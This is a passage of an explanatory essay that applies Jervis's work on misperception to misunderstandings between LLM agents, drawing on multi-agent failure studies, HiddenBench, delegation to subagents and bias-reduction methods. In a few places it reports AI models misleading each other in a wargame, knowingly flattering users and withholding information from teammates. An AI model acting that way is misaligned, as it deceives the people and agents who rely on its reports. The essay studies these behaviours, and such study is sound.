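The models in Payne's wargame had reasons to mislead each other, but receivers can also misunderstand messages that aren't meant to deceive. Jervis's Hypothesis 5 predicts misunderstanding when the sender and receiver have different concerns and information.

Jervis takes his main example from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter. On 27 November 1941, ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Washington warned General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short thought the warning meant sabotage. According to Jervis, officials in Washington did not realise how much those at Pearl Harbor saw sabotage as the main danger. They also wrongly believed that Short had received decoded Japanese diplomatic messages that pointed to a possible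 surprise attack.

Short had other worries and had not seen the decoded messages, so he might have misread the warning whatever officials in Washington believed about him. But their false belief that he had seen the messages made a misreading more likely, because it gave them little reason to explain what "hostile action" meant.

Receivers can make the same mistake about senders. Jervis pointed out that Americans who knew about the secret U-2 flights may sometimes have misread Soviet messages, because they wrongly assumed that the Soviet officials who wrote them knew about the flights too.

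A person's current work also affects how she reads a message. In another of Jervis's examples, a person helping a country with its schools hears someone mention the need for economic development and assumes he means education. If she had been working on political stability, she would have connected his remark with that instead.

### Common ground

Common ground is the information that two parties share and know that they share. If Short had seen the decoded messages without Washington knowing, the two would have had the same information but no common ground, and Washington would still have needed to explain what it meant.

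The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described in 1991 how people build common ground as they talk. A speaker looks for signs that the listener has understood, such as a nod or a sensible answer, and a listener who is unsure can ask. People can do this in writing too, but it takes more effort. Short replied to the warning that he had put his command on alert against sabotage. His reply showed how he had interpreted the warning, but nobody in Washington corrected him.

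### How a message between agents loses its context

Two AI agents can misunderstand each other in much the same way:

1. The first agent's context window fills up with instructions, files and earlier messages.
2. The agent reasons about what to do, often at length.
3. It sends a short message whose meaning may depend on anything it has read or worked out.
4. The second agent interprets the message using its own context window, which contains different instructions and files.

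If the two agents are copies of one model, they have the same general knowledge and would probably interpret an ambiguous phrase in similar ways given the same text. But that does not help when only one of them has the reason for a message in its context window.

Suppose a grocery chain and a dairy each use an agent to manage deliveries. The dairy's agent uses an access key, which works like a password, to see the chain's stock levels. One evening, after a data leak at another company, the chain's security team tells the chain's agent to replace every supplier's key. The agent turns off the dairy's key and writes to the dairy's agent, "Your access to stock data ended at 18:00." It plans to send a new key in the morning.

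The dairy's agent knows nothing about the leak. Its files show that the dairy's contract is up for renewal in two weeks, and a sales manager has noted that the chain is talking to a rival dairy. The agent concludes that the chain is about to leave and demands payment in advance for the next delivery. The chain's agent, which has not seen the manager's note, may take this demand as an attempt to pressure the chain before the renewal.

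The dairy's agent may have reasoned well from what it had. Say it first put the chance that the chain was leaving at 10 per cent. It thinks a chain that was leaving would cut off access without explanation half the time, and a chain that was staying only 2 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the chain is leaving becomes:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.74

Now suppose the message had added that every supplier was getting a new key. A chain that was leaving might say this as an excuse, so the dairy's agent might think such a message twice as likely from a chain that was leaving (4 per cent) as from one that was staying (2 per cent). The chance would then be:

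(0.1 × 0.04) / (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.18

The dairy's agent would still be slightly more suspicious than before, but probably not enough to demand payment in advance.

### Missing facts, false beliefs and unasked questions

Three different failures could have contributed to this misunderstanding.

| Failure | In the example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | The dairy's agent had no information about the new keys | Read both context windows |
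| A false belief that the fact was shared | The chain's agent expected the dairy's agent to know why access had ended | Ask the chain's agent what the dairy's agent will conclude |
| A failure to ask | The dairy's agent demanded payment without asking why access had ended | See whether it could have asked and had reason to |

All three occurred before Pearl Harbor. Short didn't have the decoded messages, officials in Washington thought he did, and Short didn't ask what "hostile action" meant.

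Only the false belief is an illusion of transparency, because it means the chain's agent overestimated how well the dairy's agent could discern its intentions. The chain's agent could have sent the same message without this error. It may have known the message was unclear but had orders not to discuss security, or it may have written the message without considering what the dairy's agent knew, and so had no belief about that. A record of the messages would look the same in all three cases.

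Researchers therefore have to measure the sender's belief separately. Asking an agent what the receiver knows may change what it writes next, just as the extra question in the Director Task changed which block models chose, so researchers could instead ask a copy of the agent with the same context window. They could then send the message to 100 copies of the dairy's agent. If the chain's agent predicts that 80 will see a routine change and only 30 do, it has overestimated by 50 percentage points. A third agent that had read the chain's files but not written the message could also predict the number, as the observers did in the negotiation experiment, to show how much of the error came from knowledge alone.

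### What studies of failed agent teams have measured

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that teams of agents often fail in the same ways as human teams, but that some of these failures can be more common among agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to count such failures, sorts them into 14 types using 1,642 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did) from seven systems. The rate was 6.8 per cent for failing to ask for clarification and 0.85 per cent for withholding information.

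Cemri and colleagues suggest that some agents lack "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know and want. But they inferred this from the traces and did not measure what any agent believed about another. An agent that fails to ask may wrongly think it has understood, or it may have learned to produce an answer whenever it receives a request. The low rate of withholding could also mean that the agents had few private facts to withhold. The models are now old, so both rates may have changed.

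A later study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), examined 3,211 debates in which groups of agents reached a wrong answer after more than one round. It compared these with 500 debates that ended correctly.

| Type of error | Debates that ended correctly | Debates that ended wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
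| Failure to recover from a mistake | 37% | 94% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made as many reasoning errors as failed ones but corrected more of them. Part of this difference comes from sorting the groups by outcome, since a group that makes an error and still ends up wrong has almost by definition failed to correct it.

Missing facts contributed to the failures. Letting agents search for information reduced the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not reliably reduce failures, and larger teams more often suppressed a correct answer that only a minority supported. Pitre and colleagues also recorded agents' stated confidence in their answers, but this does not measure what an agent believes a teammate knows. In many of these debates,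 the agents had seen the right answer but did not adopt it, which is a different problem from holding different information.

### Tests in which each agent holds part of the evidence

Researchers can study how differences in information affect agents by choosing which facts each one gets. In a hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985 to study human groups, every member gets some facts that favour a wrong option. The facts that favour the right option are divided among the members, so nobody can find it alone.

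Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 such tasks called HiddenBench. In one, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency: North Hill, East Town or West City. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the other two places have supplies or shelter. Each also has one private fact:

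- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A large fire has blocked the truck.

Together, the first two facts rule out the bridge and the last two cast doubt on the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice. The experimenters did not tell the agents that they had different facts.

The next table shows how often human groups and groups of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly on three tasks of this kind.

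| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

People have this problem too, but discussion helped them more, closing 54 per cent of the gap between the first and last columns, compared with 31 per cent for the agents.

Across all 65 tasks, groups from 15 models answered correctly an average of 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all the facts. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1 per cent. Some newer models did badly, and GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Larger groups usually did worse. Groups of three GPT-4.1 agents were right 51.4 per cent of the time and groups of seven only 2.3 per cent, although the tasks differed between group sizes and there were only five for the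 largest groups.

These figures do not measure how often agents would fail at ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it could usually solve with all the facts and rarely without them. They kept 57 of the 200 tasks it wrote. All 15 models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Why agents leave out what they know

Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others might know but have not said. However, they inferred this from the groups' accuracy, and some of their further experiments with GPT-4.1 suggest that this failure explains only part of the problem.

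Telling the agents in the prompt that they had different information raised accuracy from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent, about a quarter of the way to the 73.3 per cent that agents achieved with all the facts. If the agents' main problem had been assuming that everyone knew the same things, correcting that assumption should have helped more. Telling them to share all their information raised accuracy to 46.7 per cent, which was still less than half of the way.

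When the software put all of each agent's facts into that agent's first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them, and the main difficulty was getting them into the discussion.

An agent may leave out a fact because it looks unimportant by itself. An agent that knows only that the river is just below the bridge may decide that people can still cross and not mention the water level. The water level becomes important only to someone who also knows about the dam. An agent that leaves it out for this reason has not assumed that the others know it.

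Agents may also agree too soon. In some groups, an agent accepted East Town before the private facts came up, while agents in better groups noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more. Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. GPT-4.1 groups then reached 80 per cent on the 18 tasks, without being told that their information differed. This suggests that much of the failure came from how agents usually discussed the tasks, but the procedure changed both what they shared and how readily they agreed, so the result does not separate the effects of the two changes.

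*BASIS* (2026) comes closer to studying what agents believe about each other's knowledge. It uses the HiddenBench tasks and tells agents to consider what evidence the others might have or lack, and what they might believe. If agents wrote down their answers, researchers could compare them with the facts the others had. An agent that listed its own private fact as something a teammate knew would be making the same error Washington made about Short.

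Sharing information and asking for it may need separate training. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' categories to three small models on HiddenBench and two other sets of tasks. Its training method made agents less likely to ignore teammates or go ahead without clarification. But the share of conversations in which a judge model found agents withholding information hardly changed, at 18.5 and 18.7 per cent. Both figures are far above the 0.85 per cent in the earlier study, perhaps because agents in HiddenBench have private facts to withhold. The models, tasks and judges also differed, so this comparison is weak evidence.

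### Vague instructions to subagents

Agents can also misunderstand each other when one gives work to another. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent divides a question into parts and creates subagents to research them. Each subagent has its own context window, so it knows the user's question only through the lead agent's instructions.

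At first the developers let the lead agent write short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both researched supply chains in 2025. Both topics were reasonable readings of the request. The subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked, so they had little chance to correct the misunderstanding. The developers then taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

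Anthropic gives no count of these failures and did not measure what the lead agent expected its subagents to understand. The lead agent may have thought the period was obvious. It may also have had no particular period in mind, in which case it needed a better plan. The developers had allowed short instructions, so the brevity of the instructions is weak evidence that the lead agent overestimated what its subagents knew.

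### Summaries and unseen reasoning

An agent can also lose track of its own reasons. When a long task has nearly filled the context window, some systems replace earlier text with a summary. The agent writing the summary has to guess which details it will need later, and whoever reads the summary may not know anything is missing. In the dairy example, the chain's agent might summarize the evening as "Ended suppliers' access; dairy demanded payment in advance." By the next morning, neither agent would have the reason for the change in its context.

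The risk of losing a detail grows with each summary. If each summary has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a detail, that detail has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five summaries (0.9⁵). Anthropic's system reduces this risk by saving the lead agent's research plan outside the context window, where the agent can read it again.

Delegation through several layers can cause similar losses. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimated these losses partly from Cemri and colleagues' traces. In its model, a system with two layers keeps 53.6 per cent of what a single agent would, one with three keeps 28.7 per cent, and one with four keeps 15.4 per cent. Instructions that go astray account for little of the loss, since without them each added layer would still keep only 57.1 per cent.

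These two figures imply that about 6 per cent of instructions go astray. The model treats each one as having the same independent chance *q* of failing, so the chance of at least one failure in *h* instructions is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*h*

If *q* is 0.06, the chance that at least one of ten instructions fails is 46 per cent. The estimate is uncertain. It leaves out 627 of the 1,642 traces, most of them because the records rarely showed when one agent stopped and another began. It also counts every kind of misalignment between agents as a failed instruction, including some that may have had nothing to do with missing information.

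Agents can also misunderstand each other because the receiver doesn't see the sender's reasoning. An agent may compare five options before it writes "Use the second supplier", but the receiver sees only that instruction, like the outsiders in Jervis's Hypothesis 6, who missed the planning meetings. In some systems, the software also removes old reasoning from the sender's context window. If the receiver later asks why the sender chose that supplier, the sender may have to construct an explanation from what remains, and this may not be the original reason.

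### What agents can gain from shared records

A software agent can pass another agent its full instructions and files in seconds, which people cannot do. General Short, for example, could not have read everything that officials in Washington had read that month. Anthropic recommends that subagents save some of their work in shared files and send the lead agent a reference to it. The lead agent can then use the original instead of a summary that may have been distorted as it passed through several other agents.

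Sharing a file does not by itself create common ground. The sender may assume that the receiver has read the file when it has only received a reference to it. Software can record which files an agent has opened, so the sender can check. A similar record of who had received the decoded Japanese messages would have shown Washington that Short had not received them.

The benefit was large in the HiddenBench experiment in which the software disclosed everything, but that experiment used short lists of mostly relevant facts. Real files may run to thousands of pages, and two agents with different tasks may notice different things in them. Even if Short had received the decoded messages, his concern about sabotage could have influenced how he read them.

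Companies also have good reasons to keep some records private. Washington restricted the decoded messages to hide the fact that it could read them. A company that gives its agent a secret risks the agent revealing it, as many models did in Zhang's role-play tests.

The grocery chain could keep its security files private and still give suppliers a log showing that 40 companies had lost access at 18:00, without naming them or explaining why. If the dairy's agent could trust the log, it would be better evidence than the chain's word, because a chain that wanted to drop one dairy would have no reason to cut off 39 other suppliers.

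## What reduces these errors, and at what cost

The suppliers' log would help the dairy's agent by giving it a fact it lacked. In 1968 Jervis proposed five safeguards for governments, most of which would instead change how decision-makers treat the evidence they already have. Researchers have since tested some of these ideas, though seldom on people judging a real rival.

### Knowing about the error

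The first safeguard is knowing that our theories influence how we read each new report. Jervis pointed out that an inference may seem self-evident to people only because of what they already believe, so many events support their image of a rival less than they think. He hoped that leaders who knew this would look more closely at evidence that others thought contradicted their views.

Knowing about the illusion of transparency seems to help nervous public speakers. In an experiment by Savitsky and Gilovich (2003), some speakers learned beforehand that audiences see less of a speaker's nervousness than the speaker expects. According to a summary from Colby College, these speakers felt more relaxed and rated their speeches more highly than speakers in the other conditions did, and observers also thought their speeches were better.

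Gloth's (2011) master's thesis, *The illusion of transparency and public speaking*, repeated the comparison with 31 students who strongly feared other people's disapproval. Some learned about the illusion, some were told only that they should not worry, and some received no advice. The results did not match the earlier ones, but each group had only about ten students. A difference would have needed to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically reliable, so the thesis could easily have missed a real benefit.

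Telling speakers that they look calmer than they expect may correct something other than anchoring. MacInnis, Mackinnon and MacIntyre (2010), in *The Illusion of Transparency and Normative Beliefs About Anxiety During Public Speaking*, asked students about a speech they had just given, and 36 per cent thought they had looked more anxious to the audience than they had felt. Someone who started from her own feelings and adjusted downwards would think she had looked less anxious than she felt. MacInnis and colleagues suggest that people also rely on a belief that speakers are usually very nervous. The advice would help with either mistake.

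Similar information has failed in other studies. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Mandarin speakers overestimated how well Americans understood them even after learning that the Americans knew no Chinese. Keysar and Henly's warnings did not eliminate speakers' overconfidence, and Bell and Quek's prompts about the security dilemma did little to reduce people's sense of threat. The advice may have helped the nervous speakers because they only had to worry less, not judge anyone more accurately, and because they learned from it which way they were wrong. A leader who knows that her image of a rival affects her judgement still doesn't know which reports she has misread.

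### Beliefs that agree without a logical link

Jervis's second safeguard is to be suspicious of beliefs that support the same policy but have little to do with each other. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a military base from Finland. Finns who thought granting it would have grave consequences also believed the Soviets would back down if Finland stood firm. Those who thought concessions would do little harm believed the Soviets would fight. The harm a base would do to Finland has little bearing on whether the Soviets would fight for it, but Finns who held either pair of beliefs avoided a painful choice.

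Jervis thought the Finns who favoured concessions were probably right on both points, so this kind of agreement is a reason to check a view but doesn't show that it is wrong. A government could check fairly cheaply by having different analysts answer the two questions without seeing each other's work. Direct tests of this safeguard are hard to find.

### Saying in advance what would count against a view

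The third safeguard is to state expectations before events happen, along with what would count for and against them. A leader who has done this can tell when an outcome should surprise her.

Intelligence agencies teach a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. An analyst lists every plausible explanation and every piece of evidence in a table, marks which evidence conflicts with which explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should stop her from only collecting support for the explanation she already prefers.

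The technique has done poorly in tests. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use it or not, and found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias. The analysts trained in it did not follow all its steps. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who used the technique with colleagues who had no training in it. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were less coherent and slightly less accurate.

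Karvetski and Mandel (2020) found in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that the technique gave no advantage with uncertain evidence either. In an older study by Lehner and Adelman, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, it reduced bias, but only in people with no professional experience of analysis.

One weakness is that the table leaves out how likely each explanation was to begin with. Dhami, Belton and Mandel note that the technique will therefore depart from Bayes' rule when one explanation starts out much more likely than another. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a neighbour is preparing an attack, rather than an exercise, at 5 per cent. The neighbour's troops mass and lose their leave, which would happen in either case. They also receive live ammunition, which happens before nine in ten attacks but only one in ten exercises. In the table, only the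 exercise has evidence against it, so the analyst favours an attack. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack is:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

An exercise is still about twice as likely, although a 32 per cent chance of attack would justify precautions.

Correcting analysts' probabilities afterwards worked much better. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's figures so that they added up to 100 per cent. For example, if an analyst gives 70 per cent to an exercise and 50 per cent to an attack, taking 10 points off each leaves 60 and 40. The researchers then combined the figures of several analysts, and the two steps together reduced the average error by 61 per cent. But combining estimates cannot remove an error that all the analysts share, such as the Concept that misled Israeli intelligence in 1973.

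Such corrections require analysts to state probabilities. Mandel (2019) notes that they combine easily with prediction markets and forecasting tournaments, but doubts a claim that an American intelligence prediction market outperformed traditional analysis.

### Independent analysts and devil's advocates

The fourth safeguard is to stop people and organisations from tying their main task, political future or identity to one image of a rival. Jervis argued that the CIA had developed a view of the world in which espionage and secret operations mattered a great deal, and would lose its special place in government if that view proved wrong. He was replying to Allen Dulles, a former director of the agency, who had written that it had no particular policy to defend.

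This safeguard also lacks direct tests. A government could apply it by moving analysts to new countries before they become attached to a theory, but it would then lose people who know a country well.

The fifth safeguard is to have people examine the evidence on behalf of unpopular views. Before the Cuban missile crisis, several ships with very large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, which meant their cargo was bulky but light. Jervis thought that only someone trying to prove the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice this and think of missiles.

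He also thought that devil's advocates would probably be more effective if they believed what they argued. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found support for this in 2001. In their experiment, a genuine dissenter in a group stimulated more original thinking than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. The experiment did not test whether dissent helps people judge an opponent accurately.

After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. Israel still had such a unit when Hamas surprised the country in October 2023. One failure does not show that the unit was useless, since nobody knows how many smaller mistakes it prevented. But a dissenting view helps only if it reaches someone who will act on it, and Lieutenant Siman-Tov's did not in 1973. Jervis acknowledged that his safeguards would take resources from other work and increase disagreement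 inside the government.

### Imagining another person's view and asking about it

People often recommend imagining the situation from someone else's point of view. About two-thirds of the 336 people surveyed in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) expected this to make judgements of others more accurate. The paper also reports 25 experiments, with tasks such as spotting lies, telling real smiles from fake ones and predicting a partner's preferences. Overall, people told to take the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations, than people given no such instruction.

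The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, and a control group used any strategy they liked.

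| What the predictor did | Correct predictions out of 20 | Correct predictions expected |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the predictions of people who imagined their partner's day were also further off on average, and that difference was statistically reliable. Asking made predictions more accurate only for the statements the couple had discussed. Those who asked reported no more confidence than the others, so people may not notice how much asking helps.

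Asking the other person gave people new information, while imagining that person's perspective left them with what they already knew or assumed. Across the experiments, imagining the other's perspective tended to reduce egocentric bias, but this makes guesses more accurate only if people replace their own view with something closer to the other person's. Suppose a woman rates a statement +2 and her husband rates it +1. If she assumes he agrees with her, she is off by 1. If she decides he must see it differently and guesses −1, she is less egocentric but off by 2.

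A rival government may have much more reason to lie than a husband who is asked for his opinions. Still, Epley argues in *Be Mindwise* that asking and listening work better than imagination in conflicts too, because imagining the other side's view can drive opponents further apart. Governments can also use inspections and intelligence to learn what a rival would not tell them, as the Warsaw Pact did through its spy at NATO headquarters.

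### Removing information from a model's context

Developers can remove a fact from a model's context window, as Zhang's filter did with speech a character could not hear. Christian and Mazor consult a fresh copy of the model, a method they call self-blinding. They tested it on 65 decisions about people, varying race and gender to make 520 prompts. The next table shows, for several simpler methods, the typical factor by which a model's odds of answering "yes" differed from its odds when it was not given the person's race or gender.

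| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 47 | 4 |
| Told not to discriminate | 130 | 12 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 100 | 12 |
| Told to answer as if it did not know them | 10,000 | 235 |
| Given a version without them, with the original still in context | 1,400 | 45 |

The instructions reduced some average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the uninformed ones. These factors can exaggerate the practical effect, because a model whose odds of answering "yes" rise from 1,000:1 to 1,000,000:1 still answers "yes". The last row shows that even a clean version of the question did not solve the problem while the original stayed in the context window.

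When models received a decision from a copy of themselves that had seen a prompt without race and gender, their answers moved closer to those they gave without that information, and they no longer reliably favoured any group. But they seldom consulted a copy without prompting. Even when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted one only 24 per cent of the time, so a developer would do better to have the software consult the copy automatically.

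Christian and Mazor also tested sycophancy with 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning. Each prompt contained both sides' stories, and only the labels showed which side was the user's. Both models favoured the user. When GPT-4.1 saw verdicts from a copy of itself that did not know who the user was, it accepted 83 per cent of those that favoured the user and 76 per cent of those that did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. However, the labels were still in the context window, so they could have influenced the answer in the same way as before. Software could avoid this by giving the user the copy's verdict directly.

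To stop a model from echoing an official's opinion of a neighbouring country, a government could use self-blinding, which means giving the reports to a fresh copy of the model and leaving her opinion out. It could also remove the country's name so that the model could not rely on its existing image of the country. But removing the name would hide the country's past behaviour, which is legitimate evidence of its intentions.

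### Instructions, settings and retraining

Instructions are easier to use than filters because nobody has to identify which facts to remove. Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera and colleagues' simulation with one small model, running it ten times for each change to the prompt or settings.

| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Added about 50 words summarising research on escalation | 8% |
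| Told the model to write about balancing its aims against the risks | 28% |
| Told the model to write about ways to de-escalate | 57% |
| Halved the temperature, which controls how random the output is | 38% |
| Reduced the temperature almost to zero | 48% |

Instructing the model to consider de-escalation had much more effect than giving it information about escalation, though the instruction may have worked simply because it gave the model a goal. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely action more often, so it should reduce rare, extreme choices.

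Neither result shows that the model understood the other countries better. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to an aggressor could still get a good score.

Retraining changes the model itself, so its effects don't depend on someone writing the right prompt. Elbaum and Panter suggest training models further on examples from international relations, but did not try it. They note that the model that escalated most in Rivera and colleagues' study was the only one not trained on human feedback. This is weak evidence that such training reduces escalation, because the models differed in other ways. CogBias argues that training on human feedback may also make models more sycophantic. Developers who retrain a model to correct one error therefore need to check for others.

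### The cost of overcorrection

An instruction can also replace one bias with its opposite. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it went from favouring the user to favouring the other party, about two-thirds as strongly. In a scholarship decision, it at first favoured men. When told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender or race, it favoured women almost three times as strongly as it had favoured men.

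Jervis warned of the same problem in people, writing that "too little rigidity can be as bad as too much". A leader who learns to doubt her impression that a rival is hostile will do better against a frightened rival and worse against an aggressor.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a neighbour is an aggressor. Her adviser argues that she always overestimates hostility and that the right figure is 15 per cent. Arming against a peaceful neighbour would do 10 units of harm, counting the risk of an arms race. Failing to arm against an aggressor would do 40 units of harm.

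| Chance that the neighbour is an aggressor | Expected cost of arming | Expected cost of not arming |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| 15% | 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 | 0.15 × 40 = 6 |

If she accepts the correction, she will not arm. That leaves her 2.5 units better off than arming would if the adviser's figure is right, and 10 units worse off if hers is. She should therefore accept it only if she is more than 80 per cent sure that he is right, because at 80 per cent the expected gain (0.8 × 2.5) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 10).

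If she lost only 20 units by failing to arm against an aggressor, she would need to be 27 per cent sure. If she lost 100, she should arm whichever figure is right.

The adviser should still report the probability he believes. If he raises it from 15 to 40 per cent to be safe, and the leader then also allows for how much harm an attack would do, they count that harm twice.

In the original example, the better choice has an expected cost of 6 units whichever figure is used. An inspection that reliably revealed the neighbour's intentions would therefore be worth paying for if it cost less than 6 units, even if the leader and her adviser never agreed about her bias.
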